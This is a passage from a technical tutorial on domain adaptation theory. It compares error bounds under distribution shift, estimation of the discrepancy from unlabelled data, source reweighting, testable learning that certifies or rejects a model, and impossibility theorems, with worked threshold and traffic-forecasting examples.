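The order of the two bounds reverses if the model has no source error. Suppose S = T, both uniform on [0, 1], with threshold classifiers again. Let f_S be the threshold at 0.5, which h has learned exactly, and let f_T be 1 on (0.1, 0.31] and on (0.5, 1]. The model's target error is 0.21. A threshold at 0.1 has a target error of 0.19, the lowest of any threshold, so it is k_T. It disagrees with h on 40% of inputs, so the bound of Mansour and colleagues is 0.19 + 0.4 = 0.59. This bound is loose because it depends on which hypothesis is best in the target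 domain, and two hypotheses can have almost the same target error while disagreeing on many inputs. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 0.21, which is exact, because h itself attains the joint error λ. With zero source error, their bound is never the larger of the two, since both k_S and k_T are candidates for the minimum in λ.

The term err_S(h, k_S) measures how much h and k_S disagree on the source domain, and it can be larger than the model's excess source error, which is h's source error minus k_S's. In yes-or-no classification, if h and k_S each have a source error of 0.1 but make their mistakes on different inputs, the excess is zero but err_S(h, k_S) is 0.2. A low source error for h therefore doesn't guarantee that this term is small.

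The bound of Ben-David and colleagues seems more convenient for computing a number, since λ is its only term that depends on target labels. The other bound has two such terms and also requires finding k_S, which is usually infeasible for a neural network. It is more useful for explaining that adaptation needs the best source and target hypotheses to nearly agree.

### A bound with the labelling gap

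The joint error is awkward because it mixes the difference between the labelling functions with the limitations of H. It can also rise when a learner makes the source and target inputs look alike. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which S is uniform on [−1, 0] and f_S is 1 above −1/2, while T is uniform on [1, 2] and f_T is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere is perfect in both domains. Now suppose a network's first layers shift the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1. Both distributions become uniform on [0, 1], so the discrepancy is zero. But the labels are now opposite at every point, so any classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, and the joint error has risen from 0 to 1.

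They propose a bound that replaces λ with the labelling gap:

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ err_S(h, f_S) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }.

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that S and T assign to any region where two members of H differ by more than some amount. For hypotheses that output only 0 or 1, d equals the discrepancy under the 0-1 loss, and for fractional outputs it is at least as large as the discrepancy under absolute error. The bound has the same form as the first section's L1 bound for two labelling functions, but with a smaller distance in place of L1.

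The theorem can't be right as stated, for "any function class" and with no condition on the labelling functions. Let H contain only the zero function, so that d(S, T) = 0. Let both domains share one labelling function f, so that the labelling gap is also zero. If f is 0 on every source input and 1 on every target input, the zero function has source error 0 and target error 1, so the bound would require 1 ≤ 0.

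The missing condition comes from the step of the proof that uses d(S, T). For the version with the gap on source inputs, this step replaces err_T(h, f_T) with err_S(h, f_T) and adds d(S, T) to bound the change. But d bounds this change only for pairs of functions in H, so f_T must be in H. The version with the gap on target inputs replaces err_T(h, f_S) with err_S(h, f_S), so it needs f_S in H. Using the smaller of the two gaps requires both f_S and f_T to be in H. The L1 bound needs no such condition because the L1 distance covers every region, including those where h and f_T disagree.

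Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, make the same substitution in their bounds, on the condition that H is large enough to contain both labelling functions or contains functions close to them. If f_T is only close to H, the version with the source gap needs an additional term, the minimum over k in H of err_S(k, f_T) + err_T(k, f_T). This term comes from applying the error-change bound with f_T as the labelling function in both domains.

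When the condition holds, the labelling gap is never smaller than λ. If f_T is in H, it is a candidate for the minimum in the joint error. Its target error is zero and its source error is the labelling gap on S, so λ is at most that gap. The same argument with f_S covers the gap on T. The two bounds tie in the example where Zhao and colleagues report that theirs is tighter. The example uses the two domains above, before the shift, and classifiers that output 0 on one interval and 1 elsewhere. They give λ = 1 and a labelling gap of 1/2, but the classifier that outputs 0 exactly between −1 and −1/2 makes no source errors and is wrong on half of the target inputs, so λ is 1/2.

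The labelling gap is easier to interpret, and sometimes to estimate, because it doesn't involve a search over H. In the threshold example, f_S and f_T differ only on (0.5, 0.6], so the gap is 0.1 on S and 0.125 on T, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. The theorem's proof doesn't cover this case, because neither labelling function is a threshold classifier. The bound still holds, because the total variation distance between S and T is also 0.2, and enlarging H can't raise the discrepancy above that distance. Adding f_T to H would lower λ from 0.325 to 0.1 without raising the discrepancy, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues would then also be 0.4.

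### Two versions for squared error

Squared error fails the triangle inequality, so lines 1 and 3 of the proofs need replacing. Line 2 survives, since it only uses the definition of the discrepancy, now with squared differences as the loss. Let k be any hypothesis in H and write

- a for the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of h against f_S on source inputs,
- b for the RMSE of k against f_S on source inputs,
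- c for the RMSE of k against f_T on target inputs,
- d for the discrepancy under squared error.

One option is the relaxed triangle inequality with a factor of 2. Line 1 becomes err_T(h, f_T) ≤ 2·err_T(h, k) + 2c². Line 2 gives err_T(h, k) ≤ err_S(h, k) + d. Line 3 becomes err_S(h, k) ≤ 2a² + 2b². Together,

target MSE ≤ 4a² + 4b² + 2d + 2c²,

where MSE is the mean squared error. The source terms have a factor of 4 because they pass through the relaxed inequality twice.

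The alternative is to work with RMSE, which is a norm and satisfies the ordinary triangle inequality, and to square only where the discrepancy enters. Line 1 says that the target RMSE of h is at most the RMSE between h and k on T, plus c. By line 3, the RMSE between h and k on S is at most a + b. Line 2 holds for squares, so the RMSE between h and k on T is at most √((a + b)² + d). Hence

target RMSE ≤ √((a + b)² + d) + c.

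Suppose the model has a source RMSE of 0.1, k has an RMSE of 0.1 in both domains, and the discrepancy is 0.05. The factor-2 route bounds the target MSE by 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.20. The root-norm route bounds the target RMSE by √(0.04 + 0.05) + 0.1 = 0.4, and therefore the target MSE by 0.16.

The root-norm bound is never looser than the factor-2 bound, because squaring it and applying the factor-2 inequality twice gives the factor-2 bound. The advantage is greatest when the shift is harmless. If k is perfect in both domains and the discrepancy is zero, the root-norm bound on the target MSE is a², which is the source error itself. The factor-2 bound is 4a², and better data or a better H would not reduce the factor of 4. Choosing the best t at each step in the adjustable inequality from the previous section also gives the root-norm bound.

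We can also check both bounds on the constant speed forecasts from the end of the previous section, for which the ordinary bound fails. If k is the forecast of 40, then a and d are 0, and b and c are 10. The root-norm bound on the weekend MSE is (10 + 10)² = 400, which equals the actual MSE. The factor-2 bound is 600.

It is tempting to simplify the root-norm bound by splitting the square root, which gives

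target RMSE ≤ a + b + c + √d.

This bound is valid and has the familiar form of source error plus joint error plus a discrepancy term. Swapping the domains shows that the RMSE changes by at most b + c + √d in either direction. But the split makes the bound loose when the discrepancy is similar in size to the squared errors. In the numerical example, the bound is 0.524 for the RMSE and 0.27 for the MSE, which is worse than the factor-2 bound.

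The same fix works for Mansour and colleagues' theorem. If k_T replaces k, the target RMSE of h is at most √(e² + d) plus the lowest target RMSE in H, where e is the RMSE between h and k_T on source inputs.

### Fixing the model in the discrepancy

The discrepancy takes the worst case over all pairs in H, but line 2 of the proof of Ben-David and colleagues uses only pairs that contain the model. The hypothesis-dependent discrepancy keeps the model h fixed and searches over the other member:

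disc_h(S, T) = the maximum over k in H of | err_S(h, k) − err_T(h, k) |.

For a fixed h, the largest value of |err_T(h, k) − err_S(h, k)| over k in H can replace disc(S, T) in that proof without any other change. It is never larger than disc(S, T) if h is in H, but the proof no longer requires h to be in H. An upper bound on the target error needs only the largest value of err_T(h, k) − err_S(h, k), without the absolute value. The absolute value is still needed to bound the change in error in both directions.

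In the threshold example, the worst k for the model h is the classifier that always outputs 0. It disagrees with h on (0.5, 1], which has probability 0.5 under S and 0.625 under T. The hypothesis-dependent discrepancy is therefore 0.125 instead of 0.2, with or without the absolute value. This lowers the bound of Ben-David and colleagues from 0.625 to 0.55. The proof above of the theorem of Mansour and colleagues also applies line 2 to a pair containing h, so their bound falls from 0.425 to 0.35.

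Another family of bounds measures the change in disagreement with an f-divergence, a class of distances between distributions that includes the KL divergence. Wang and Mao define a version restricted to the disagreements between h and other members of H. For a loss between 0 and 1, their KL bound replaces the discrepancy with √(2D), where D is the maximum, over k in H and real numbers t, of t·err_T(h, k) − ln(the average of e^(t·L(h(x), k(x))) over S). D is at most the KL divergence of T from S, and the bound still includes λ. For the threshold model, D is 0.032 and √(2D) is 0.25, twice the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded variables, improves the term to √(D/2), or 0.126. The measure is mainly useful for training. The theory in an earlier framework by Acuna and colleagues needed an absolute value that its algorithm left out, and Wang and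 Mao's measure removes this mismatch. In their tests on Office-Home, a set of 15,500 images in four visual styles, the best variant classified 70.2% of target images correctly, against 68.5% for the earlier method. They also prove a version without the square root, which restricts k to hypotheses with a low source error and is tighter when the model's own source error is small.

### Removing the best source error from the classification bound

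If a learner minimises source error, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues becomes, up to sampling error,

best source error in H + disc_h(S, T) + λ.

The joint error includes the source error of k, which is at least the best source error in H, so the bound counts that best error twice. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) shows that a different training method removes the extra term.

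The idea is to replace line 3, which bounds err_S(h, k) by the model's source error plus that of k. Suppose that training could ensure directly that, for every k in H,

err_S(h, k) ≤ err_S(k, f_S) + ε.

In words, no hypothesis in H disagrees with the model much more often than it disagrees with the source labels. A model with this property is multiaccurate, a notion from complexity theory and research on algorithmic fairness. Its multiaccuracy error is the smallest ε that works, or the maximum over k in H of err_S(h, k) − err_S(k, f_S). The source error of h no longer appears in line 3, and the rest of the proof gives

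err_T(h, f_T) ≤ multiaccuracy error + disc_h(S, T) + λ,

with the one-sided form of disc_h. By the triangle inequality, the multiaccuracy error is at most the source error of h. The new bound is therefore never worse than the old one for the same model.

Stavropoulos also combines the first two terms into a single quantity, the shift multiaccuracy error:

SMAE(h) = the maximum over k in H of err_T(h, k) − err_S(k, f_S).

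It compares the model's disagreement with k on target inputs to the source error of k. If k attains λ, then err_T(h, k) is at most err_S(k, f_S) + SMAE(h), and adding err_T(k, f_T) gives

err_T(h, f_T) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

SMAE(h) is at most the multiaccuracy error plus disc_h(S, T), so the bound that uses SMAE(h) is the sharper one. Computing SMAE(h) requires source labels and target inputs but no target labels, so a learner can try to minimise it directly. A common alternative is to reweight the source data to reduce the discrepancy, but Stavropoulos points out that this can raise the joint error by any amount, undetected. Multiaccurate training does not change the source distribution, so λ also stays the same.

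An algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues produces multiaccurate classifiers from labelled source data, using an agnostic learner, which finds a nearly best hypothesis in H whatever the labels are. If the learner comes within ε of the best error using m examples, the algorithm reaches a multiaccuracy error of order ε with roughly m/ε² examples. The classifier is usually randomised, so it may give the same input different labels, and it need not be in H. The two inequalities above hold for any metric loss, but this algorithm is for classification.

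When the two domains are identical, λ is twice the best error in H. The classical bound for an error-minimising model is then three times the best error, and the multiaccurate bound is twice the best error. The theorem of Mansour and colleagues can be tighter than both, since it gives the best error itself if the model is k_S. Stavropoulos also uses the shift multiaccuracy error in testable learning, where a learner may refuse to return a model if it detects a shift.

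The threshold example shows how the two kinds of training compare. The model h with its threshold at 0.5 has the lowest source error in H, 0.1, but it isn't multiaccurate. The classifier "always 0" disagrees with h on half of the source inputs and with the labels on only 40%, so h's multiaccuracy error is also 0.1, no better than its source error. An alternative is a randomised classifier that outputs 0 up to 0.5 and, above 0.5, outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the fraction of source inputs there that have the label 1. No threshold classifier disagrees with it more often than with the source labels, so its multiaccuracy error is zero. Its one-sided hypothesis-dependent discrepancy is 0.1, and its bound is 0 + 0.1 + 0.325 = 0.425, against 0.55 for h.

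The other classifier has higher actual errors than h in both domains: 0.16 against 0.1 on the source and 0.275 against 0.25 on the target. Someone who chose between the two by their guarantees would therefore pick the one with the slightly higher target error.

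## Estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled data

The discrepancy never compares a hypothesis with a labelling function, so unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate it. To estimate err_T(h, h'), one runs both hypotheses on a sample of target inputs and averages the loss between their outputs. (Sun and colleagues, who have no target inputs before the test, can't estimate this term and set it to zero by assuming S = T.)

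This is easy for one pair of hypotheses, but the discrepancy is a maximum over all pairs in H. The samples must therefore be large enough to represent both distributions for every pair at once, and computing the estimate requires finding the pair that gives the maximum.

### How the sampling error shrinks

Write Ŝ for a sample of m source inputs and T̂ for a sample of n target inputs, with equal weight on each input in a sample. The discrepancy's own triangle inequality gives

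disc(S, T) ≤ disc(S, Ŝ) + disc(Ŝ, T̂) + disc(T̂, T).

The middle term depends only on the samples. The outer terms measure how much a sample can differ from its distribution, at most, over all pairs in H. Mansour and colleagues bound these terms using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise.

To find the Rademacher complexity of H on a sample of m inputs, we assign each input +1 or −1 by a coin flip. We then find the hypothesis that makes the sum of (flip × output) as far from zero as possible, multiply the size of that sum by 2/m, and average the result over all possible flips. (Some later papers leave out the factor of 2.) The flips are independent of the inputs, so any alignment between the flips and a hypothesis's outputs is overfitting. If H can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on the sample, its complexity is about 1. If H contains only the constant hypothesis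 1, its complexity is about 1.6/√m, or 0.016 for 10,000 inputs.

For the 0-1 loss, or for absolute error with outputs that never differ by more than 1, the resulting bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

disc(S, T) ≤ disc(Ŝ, T̂) + 4·(Rad_S + Rad_T) + 3·( √(ln(4/δ)/2m) + √(ln(4/δ)/2n) ).

Rad_S and Rad_T are the complexities of H on the two samples, so every term on the right depends only on unlabelled inputs. Mansour and colleagues note that a sharper lemma reduces the 4 to 2. For squared error on the same scale, the 4 becomes 8.

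For linear models, the sampling terms shrink in proportion to 1/√m when the two samples are the same size. Suppose the weight vector has length at most Λ and every input has length at most r. The weight vector that best fits the coin flips points along the signed sum of the inputs. That sum has average length at most r√m, so the complexity is at most 2Λr/√m. Let Λr = 1/2, which keeps outputs between −1/2 and 1/2, and let δ = 0.05. When m = n, the sampling terms then add up to 16.9/√m. That is 0.53 for 1,000 inputs from each domain, 0.17 for 10,000 and 0.017 for a million, while the discrepancy itself cannot exceed 1. The smaller sample contributes most of the total, so with a million source inputs and 1,000 target inputs, the terms still add up to 0.28.

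These figures assume independent draws. A year of traffic readings at five-minute intervals yields about 105,000 inputs of twelve readings each, but consecutive inputs share eleven readings, so the effective sample size is far smaller.

The estimate also tends to be too high, because the maximum tends to fall on a pair whose difference is inflated by chance. Even two samples from the same distribution nearly always have a positive discrepancy. If H can produce every pattern on the pooled samples, disc(Ŝ, T̂) is 1 for any two samples with no input in common, even if S = T. Large neural networks can come close to this on samples of modest size. Vural and Karaca (2025), in *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation*, study networks that learn to align the two domains. Their upper bound on the number of samples required grows with the square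 of the network's depth and of its width, although they use other measures of the difference between domains.

### A formula for linear models under squared error

For linear models with squared error, the worst pair has a closed form. Let H contain the functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ Λ. Let A_S be the second-moment matrix of the source inputs, whose entries are the averages of the products of two input features, and let A_T be the same matrix for the target. For two models w and w', write u = w − w'. Then

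err_S(w, w') = average of (u·x)² over S = uᵀA_S u,

and the same holds for T, so the difference between the two domains is uᵀ(A_S − A_T)u.

The vector u has length at most 2Λ, and every vector of that length or less is possible, since one can take w = u/2 and w' = −u/2. For a symmetric matrix B, the largest value of |uᵀBu| over vectors of length 1 is the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is also the spectral norm ‖B‖. Stretching u to length 2Λ multiplies this value by 4Λ². Hence

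disc(S, T) = 4Λ² · ‖A_S − A_T‖.

If A_S = diag(1, 1), A_T = diag(1.3, 0.8) and Λ = 1, then A_S − A_T = diag(−0.3, 0.2), which has spectral norm 0.3, and the discrepancy is 1.2. The pair w = (1, 0) and w' = (−1, 0) attains this discrepancy, with a mean squared difference of 4 on the source and 5.2 on the target.

If one model is fixed at zero weights, the vector u has length at most 1 instead of 2, and the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy falls from 1.2 to 0.3. The reduction depends on which model is fixed. The discrepancy is 0.8 for a model with weights (0, 1) and still 1.2 for (1, 0), because that model belongs to the worst pair. The root-norm bound of the previous section contains the square root of the discrepancy, so reducing the discrepancy from 1.2 to 0.3 can at most halve the bound.

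Doubling Λ quadruples the discrepancy, so Λ should be only as large as needed to include the model and a hypothesis k that does well in both domains. Mansour and colleagues derive the formula for Λ = 1, then drop the factor of 4 because it does not affect their optimisation problem. Anyone who uses the matrix expression from their paper in a bound has to put the factor back.

### Classification and the search for the worst pair

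Under the 0-1 loss, the discrepancy is the largest value of |S(a) − T(a)| over regions a where two classifiers in H disagree. Finding that region is itself a classification problem. Pool equal numbers of source and target inputs, label each input with its domain, and predict "target" inside a and "source" outside. The accuracy of this rule is 1/2 + (T(a) − S(a))/2. If a contains more of the source than of the target, swap the two predictions. Either way,

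disc(Ŝ, T̂) = 2 × (best accuracy) − 1.

In the previous section's threshold example, the discrepancy is 0.2. The best rule of this kind predicts "target" for inputs above 0.2, where all the target inputs lie, and is right 60% of the time.

Usually no region separates the domains perfectly, so the search needs an agnostic learner and is much harder than finding a perfect classifier when one exists. For halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary), Mansour and colleagues list every way that halfspaces can label the pooled inputs, which takes time of order (m + n)^(2d) for d input features. With 1,000 pooled inputs and the twelve readings of a single traffic sensor as features, this takes around 10^72 steps.

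Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* that no method is fast on every data set unless P = NP. Given two finite sets of points, it is NP-hard even to tell whether their discrepancy for halfspaces is close to 1 or close to 0. The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of deciding, for points labelled +1 and −1, whether some halfspace gets nearly all the labels right or no classifier from a somewhat richer class does noticeably better than chance. It turns this into the discrepancy problem by putting the positive points in one set and the negative points in the other.

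- If a halfspace fits the labels, it disagrees with the constant classifier "always −1" on nearly all of the positive set and almost none of the negative set. The discrepancy is then close to 1.
- Conversely, suppose two halfspaces disagree much more often on one set than on the other. With outputs of ±1, their product is −1 exactly where they disagree, so the product (or its negative) predicts the labels better than chance. The product belongs to the richer class, which consists of classifiers given by the sign of a quadratic polynomial. If no such classifier beats chance, the discrepancy must be close to 0.

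This is a worst-case result, so the search may still be fast on some particular data. But any pair found by an incomplete search gives only a lower bound on disc(Ŝ, T̂), and a guarantee requires an upper bound. Similarly, if a domain classifier fails to tell source from target, the domains may be similar or the classifier may be poor. The same doubt applies to critics trained as neural networks.

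### Reweighting the source sample

A learner who finds a large discrepancy can try to reduce it by giving some source inputs more weight than others. Mansour and colleagues choose the non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that minimise the discrepancy between the weighted source sample and the target sample. They then train on the weighted source data.

For the 0-1 loss, this is a linear program with two constraints for each region where two hypotheses disagree. Regions that contain the same sample points give the same constraints, so the number of distinct constraints is finite, but it grows quickly with the dimension. For linear models under squared error, the problem is to minimise the spectral norm of a matrix that depends linearly on the weights, which can be done in polynomial time. In 2009, an example with 16 input features and several thousand points took about 15 seconds on one processor.

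Suppose a is the region where two hypotheses disagree, and it contains target points but no source points. Its weighted source probability is zero whatever the weights, so the discrepancy is at least T̂(a). The largest T̂(a) over all such regions is therefore a lower bound on the discrepancy that reweighting can achieve.

In one dimension, with threshold classifiers pointing either way, a simple algorithm reaches this bound. Sort all the points and give each source point a weight equal to the share of target points that lie between it and the next source point to its right. (The algorithm assumes that no target point lies to the left of every source point.)

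For example, let the source sample be ten speeds, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 40, 50 and 60. Let the target sample also have ten speeds, with one between 16 and 40, three between 40 and 50, three between 50 and 60, and three above 60. With equal weights the discrepancy is 0.7, because the interval from 10 to 16 contains seven source points and no target points. The algorithm gives weight 0.1 to the point at 16, 0.3 to each of the points at 40, 50 and 60, and zero to the rest. The discrepancy falls to 0.3. It can't fall further, because three of the ten target points lie between 40 and 50 with no source point among them. (Mansour and colleagues' text at one point gives the minimum as the smallest such share, but their own inequality requires the largest.)

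The example also shows a cost. Six of the ten source points now have no weight, so training relies on four labelled examples.

In a simulation by Mansour and colleagues, the source and target inputs are normally distributed with means of −1 and 1, and both have a standard deviation of 2. In both domains, the correct label is 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. A classifier trained on the unweighted sample puts its threshold at −1 and mislabels about half of the target inputs. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, and the classifier then mislabels only the inputs below −1, which are about 16% of the target inputs. When the labelling function differs between domains, unlike in this simulation, reweighting can raise the joint error without any sign of this in the data.

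Reweighting for the worst pair in H can also be too cautious, since the learner may never consider either member of that pair. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, let the weights depend on the hypothesis h instead. For a single h, the weighted source loss is one number, which would ideally equal h's error on the target sample. That error is unknown, so they take a set of hypotheses that might approximate f_T and measure how far h is from each of them on the target inputs. They then choose weights, which may be negative, that make the weighted loss equal to the midpoint between the largest and smallest of these distances. In their experiments this outperformed ordinary discrepancy minimisation on several tasks. The method depends heavily on the chosen set of hypotheses, and the source labels now influence the result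 only through that set.

### Certify the model or reject

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid computing the discrepancy by letting the learner decline to answer. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, and either outputs a model or rejects. With high probability, it must satisfy two conditions:

- Soundness: if it outputs a model, the model's target error is below a stated limit.
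- Completeness: if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, it outputs a model.

The target inputs may follow any distribution, but the source inputs must follow a known, convenient one, such as a standard Gaussian, which is rare in real data.

The learner accepts or rejects the target domain as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) contrasts this with PQ learning, where the learner abstains on individual inputs. PQ learning is more demanding, since any PQ learner can be turned into one that accepts or rejects the whole domain. Its general-purpose algorithms also rely on solving hard training problems.

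The simplest test works for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, when one such halfspace is correct in both domains. The source labels determine the boundary almost exactly, leaving only a thin wedge of inputs whose correct label is in doubt. The learner counts the target inputs in the wedge and rejects if there are too many. When the boundary need not pass through the origin, one label may be so rare in the source data that the learner can't locate the boundary. In that case, Klivans and colleagues compare a limited set of averages of products of the features in the target with those in the source. If they match, the rare label must also be rare in the target, and a constant prediction is safe.

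Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a more general test, which bounds the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy of a trained model h. With outputs of ±1, the probability that h and another classifier k disagree is (1 − average of h(x)k(x))/2, so the discrepancy is small if this average is nearly the same in both domains for every k in H. The test assumes that each k lies between two polynomials of degree at most ℓ that are close together on average over the source inputs. It multiplies h(x) by each product of up to ℓ features, averages the result in each domain, and compares the two averages. It also compares the averages of the products without h(x). If all these averages match, the disagreement between h and any k in H can be only slightly larger in the target domain than in the source domain. For d features, the test needs roughly d^ℓ averages, however many classifiers H contains.

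### What acceptance guarantees

If the test of Chandrasekaran and colleagues accepts, the target error is at most

λ + (best source error in H) + O(ε),

where ε is the accuracy the user asks for and O(ε) stands for a constant times ε. Stavropoulos replaces the soundness condition with a limit of ε on the shift multiaccuracy error, which removes the middle term.

Both guarantees still include the joint error λ, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error proportional to it. The test uses only inputs, so acceptance is not evidence that the labelling functions agree. If the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, completeness requires the learner to accept, even if every label flips. λ is then 1, and the guarantee places no useful limit on the error. For example, if weekday and weekend traffic had the same input distribution, a learner trained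 on weekday data would always accept weekend data, however much the labels differed.

Rejection is also weak evidence, because completeness requires acceptance only when the two input distributions are identical, so a learner may reject harmless shifts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues address this with "universal" learners, which must accept a wide range of target distributions. One learns intersections of k halfspaces from Gaussian source inputs and accepts if the target inputs are not too spread out and few of them lie near the model's boundary. Its test runs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, but it tolerates a joint error of only about e^(−k/ε), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a single halfspace and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.00005, so the test is of little use when the labelling changes. The slower test based on averages tolerates a joint error of order ε.

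### Running times for halfspaces

| Boundary | Source inputs | One halfspace correct in both domains? | Running time | Target error on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the origin | Centred and scaled, log-concave | Not required | polynomial in d and 1/ε | O(λ) + ε |
| Anywhere | Gaussian | Required | d^O(log 1/ε) | ε |
| Anywhere | Gaussian, or uniform on ±1 values | Not required | d^Õ(1/ε²) | λ + O(ε) |

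(Log-concave distributions have a single peak and thin tails, and include the Gaussian. The tilde hides logarithmic factors. The error in the last row is for Stavropoulos's version, whose model may be randomised.)

The last row applies when the labelling functions may differ. "Efficient" there means only that the running time is polynomial in d for a fixed ε. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is of order 100, and a polynomial of degree 100 in 1,000 features has more than 10^140 terms.

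The known lower bounds are for statistical-query algorithms, which use approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. These include gradient descent and the tests based on averages. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), a follow-up by Klivans and colleagues, proves a lower bound of d^Ω̃(log 1/ε) that applies even if one halfspace is correct in both domains, so it nearly matches the second row. For the last row, Stavropoulos proved a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) in November 2026, under the shift-multiaccuracy condition. The proof converts a learner with shift multiaccuracy error ε into an ordinary agnostic learner of halfspaces with excess error of order √ε. Agnostic learning with excess error ε takes time d^Ω(1/ε²) in the same model, so replacing ε with √ε gives d^Ω(1/ε). Whether the true exponent is nearer 1/ε or 1/ε² is open.

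Klivans and colleagues show that for some classes, such as convex sets with Gaussian inputs, certifying a model takes far longer than learning one. Without a shift, an algorithm can learn these sets to a fixed accuracy in time of about 2^√d, but any learner that must also certify or reject takes time 2^Ω(d).

### How many samples certification takes

Stavropoulos also bounded the number of samples needed, ignoring running time, in terms of Rademacher complexity, now averaged over samples of size m from S. If the complexity at size m is at most ε, then m times a polynomial in 1/ε samples, up to a constant, suffice for a shift multiaccuracy error of order ε. If the complexity at size m is still above a constant times ε, any such learner needs at least order √m samples. The lower bound assumes that H contains the constant classifiers and the negation of each of its members, and that m is at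 least of order 1/ε². So if the complexity first falls to the required level at a million inputs, the number of samples needed is between about a thousand and a million, up to constants and the polynomial factor.

The result relies on a link to a simpler problem studied in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026). A tester receives samples from an unknown distribution. It must accept if that distribution equals a known reference distribution, and reject if the average output of some function in a given class differs by more than ε between the two. Without restricting the functions to such a class, the task is impractical in high dimensions. Testing whether 100 yes-or-no features are uniformly distributed, for example, would take about 2^50 samples. With the restriction, a number of samples proportional to the class's VC dimension divided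 by ε² is enough for any reference distribution. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity gives a sharper figure because it takes the reference distribution into account.

For the upper bound, the tester estimates the Rademacher complexity of the class on the unknown distribution. If the estimate is higher than the reference distribution would produce, the tester can reject immediately. If it is low, sample averages are reliable for every function in the class, so the tester compares them with the reference averages.

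The lower bound uses a random half of m points drawn from the reference distribution. High Rademacher complexity means that some function in the class has a noticeably different average on this half than under the reference distribution, so a tester must reject the uniform distribution over the half. But a tester that draws far fewer than √m points from it will probably never see the same point twice, and without repeats its sample looks just like fresh draws from the reference distribution.

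## Deal with the difference between the labelling functions

Source labels and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the source error and the discrepancy, but the remaining term, the joint error, depends on the target labels. In the threshold example used to derive the bound, the joint error accounted for 0.325 of the bound's 0.625. Unlabelled target inputs can't reduce the uncertainty about this term, however many there are, so bounding it requires either some target labels or an assumption about them.

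### Two target labellings that fit the same data

Suppose a learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, and must predict whether traffic will jam. Take any target labelling f, and a second labelling 1 − f that gives the opposite answer on every target input. The learner's data contain no target labels, so they are identical in the two cases, and the learner outputs the same classifier h. Wherever h agrees with f it disagrees with 1 − f, so

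err_T(h, f) + err_T(h, 1 − f) = 1.

The target error is 1/2 or more in at least one of the two cases. For example, a learner with an error of 0.05 in one case has an error of 0.95 in the other.

The same argument works for any metric loss and any two target labellings f and g. By the triangle inequality, err_T(h, f) + err_T(h, g) is at least err_T(f, g), so the larger of the two errors is at least half of err_T(f, g). If weekend speeds could be either 10 miles per hour above the weekday rule everywhere or 10 below it everywhere, no forecaster can guarantee an average error below 10. Keeping the weekday rule gives an average error of exactly 10 in both cases.

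Assuming that one labelling function holds in both domains does not remove the problem. If the domains have no input in common, two functions can both fit the source labels perfectly and still give opposite labels on every target input. Either could be the shared labelling function. If the domains overlap, the shared function fixes the labels on the overlap, and only the remaining labels are free. For example, if 30% of target inputs lie where the source has none, some labelling that fits the source data gives the learner a target error of at least 0.15.

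### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions would let a learner succeed without target labels. They considered three:

1. The two input distributions are similar.
2. Some classifier in H has a low error in both domains.
3. The labelling is the same in both domains (covariate shift).

They proved that neither the first and third assumptions nor the second and third are enough on their own. Both results hold for every algorithm that has no labelled target examples, and two small constructions show why.

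The previous example shows why the inputs must be similar, if H contains both of its functions. Whichever function is the true labelling has zero error in both domains, so the joint error is zero and covariate shift holds. The target error can still be 1/2 or more. The discrepancy is 1 because the two functions never disagree on source inputs and always disagree on target inputs.

An example shows why H must contain a classifier that has low error in both domains. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, the target inputs are the even-numbered points, and H is the set of threshold classifiers. Any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so with 1,000 points of each kind the discrepancy is 0.001. The source labels follow a threshold in the middle of the grid, and the target labels follow either the same threshold or its opposite. The domains share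 no grid point, so a single labelling function can produce either case. The joint error is 0 if the target labels follow the same threshold and about 1 if they follow its opposite, and the learner can't tell which case it is in.

The first two assumptions together give a guarantee even without covariate shift, because the classical bound is the sum of the source error, the discrepancy and the joint error. Covariate shift therefore contributes less than its popularity suggests, and the paper describes it as "rather weak". But the second assumption concerns target labels, so nobody can check it from the data the learner is supposed to have.

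Later work on sample sizes is also mostly discouraging. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner showed that the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when the domains are closely related and a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. But they also found settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs and the number of source labels depends only on the VC dimension.

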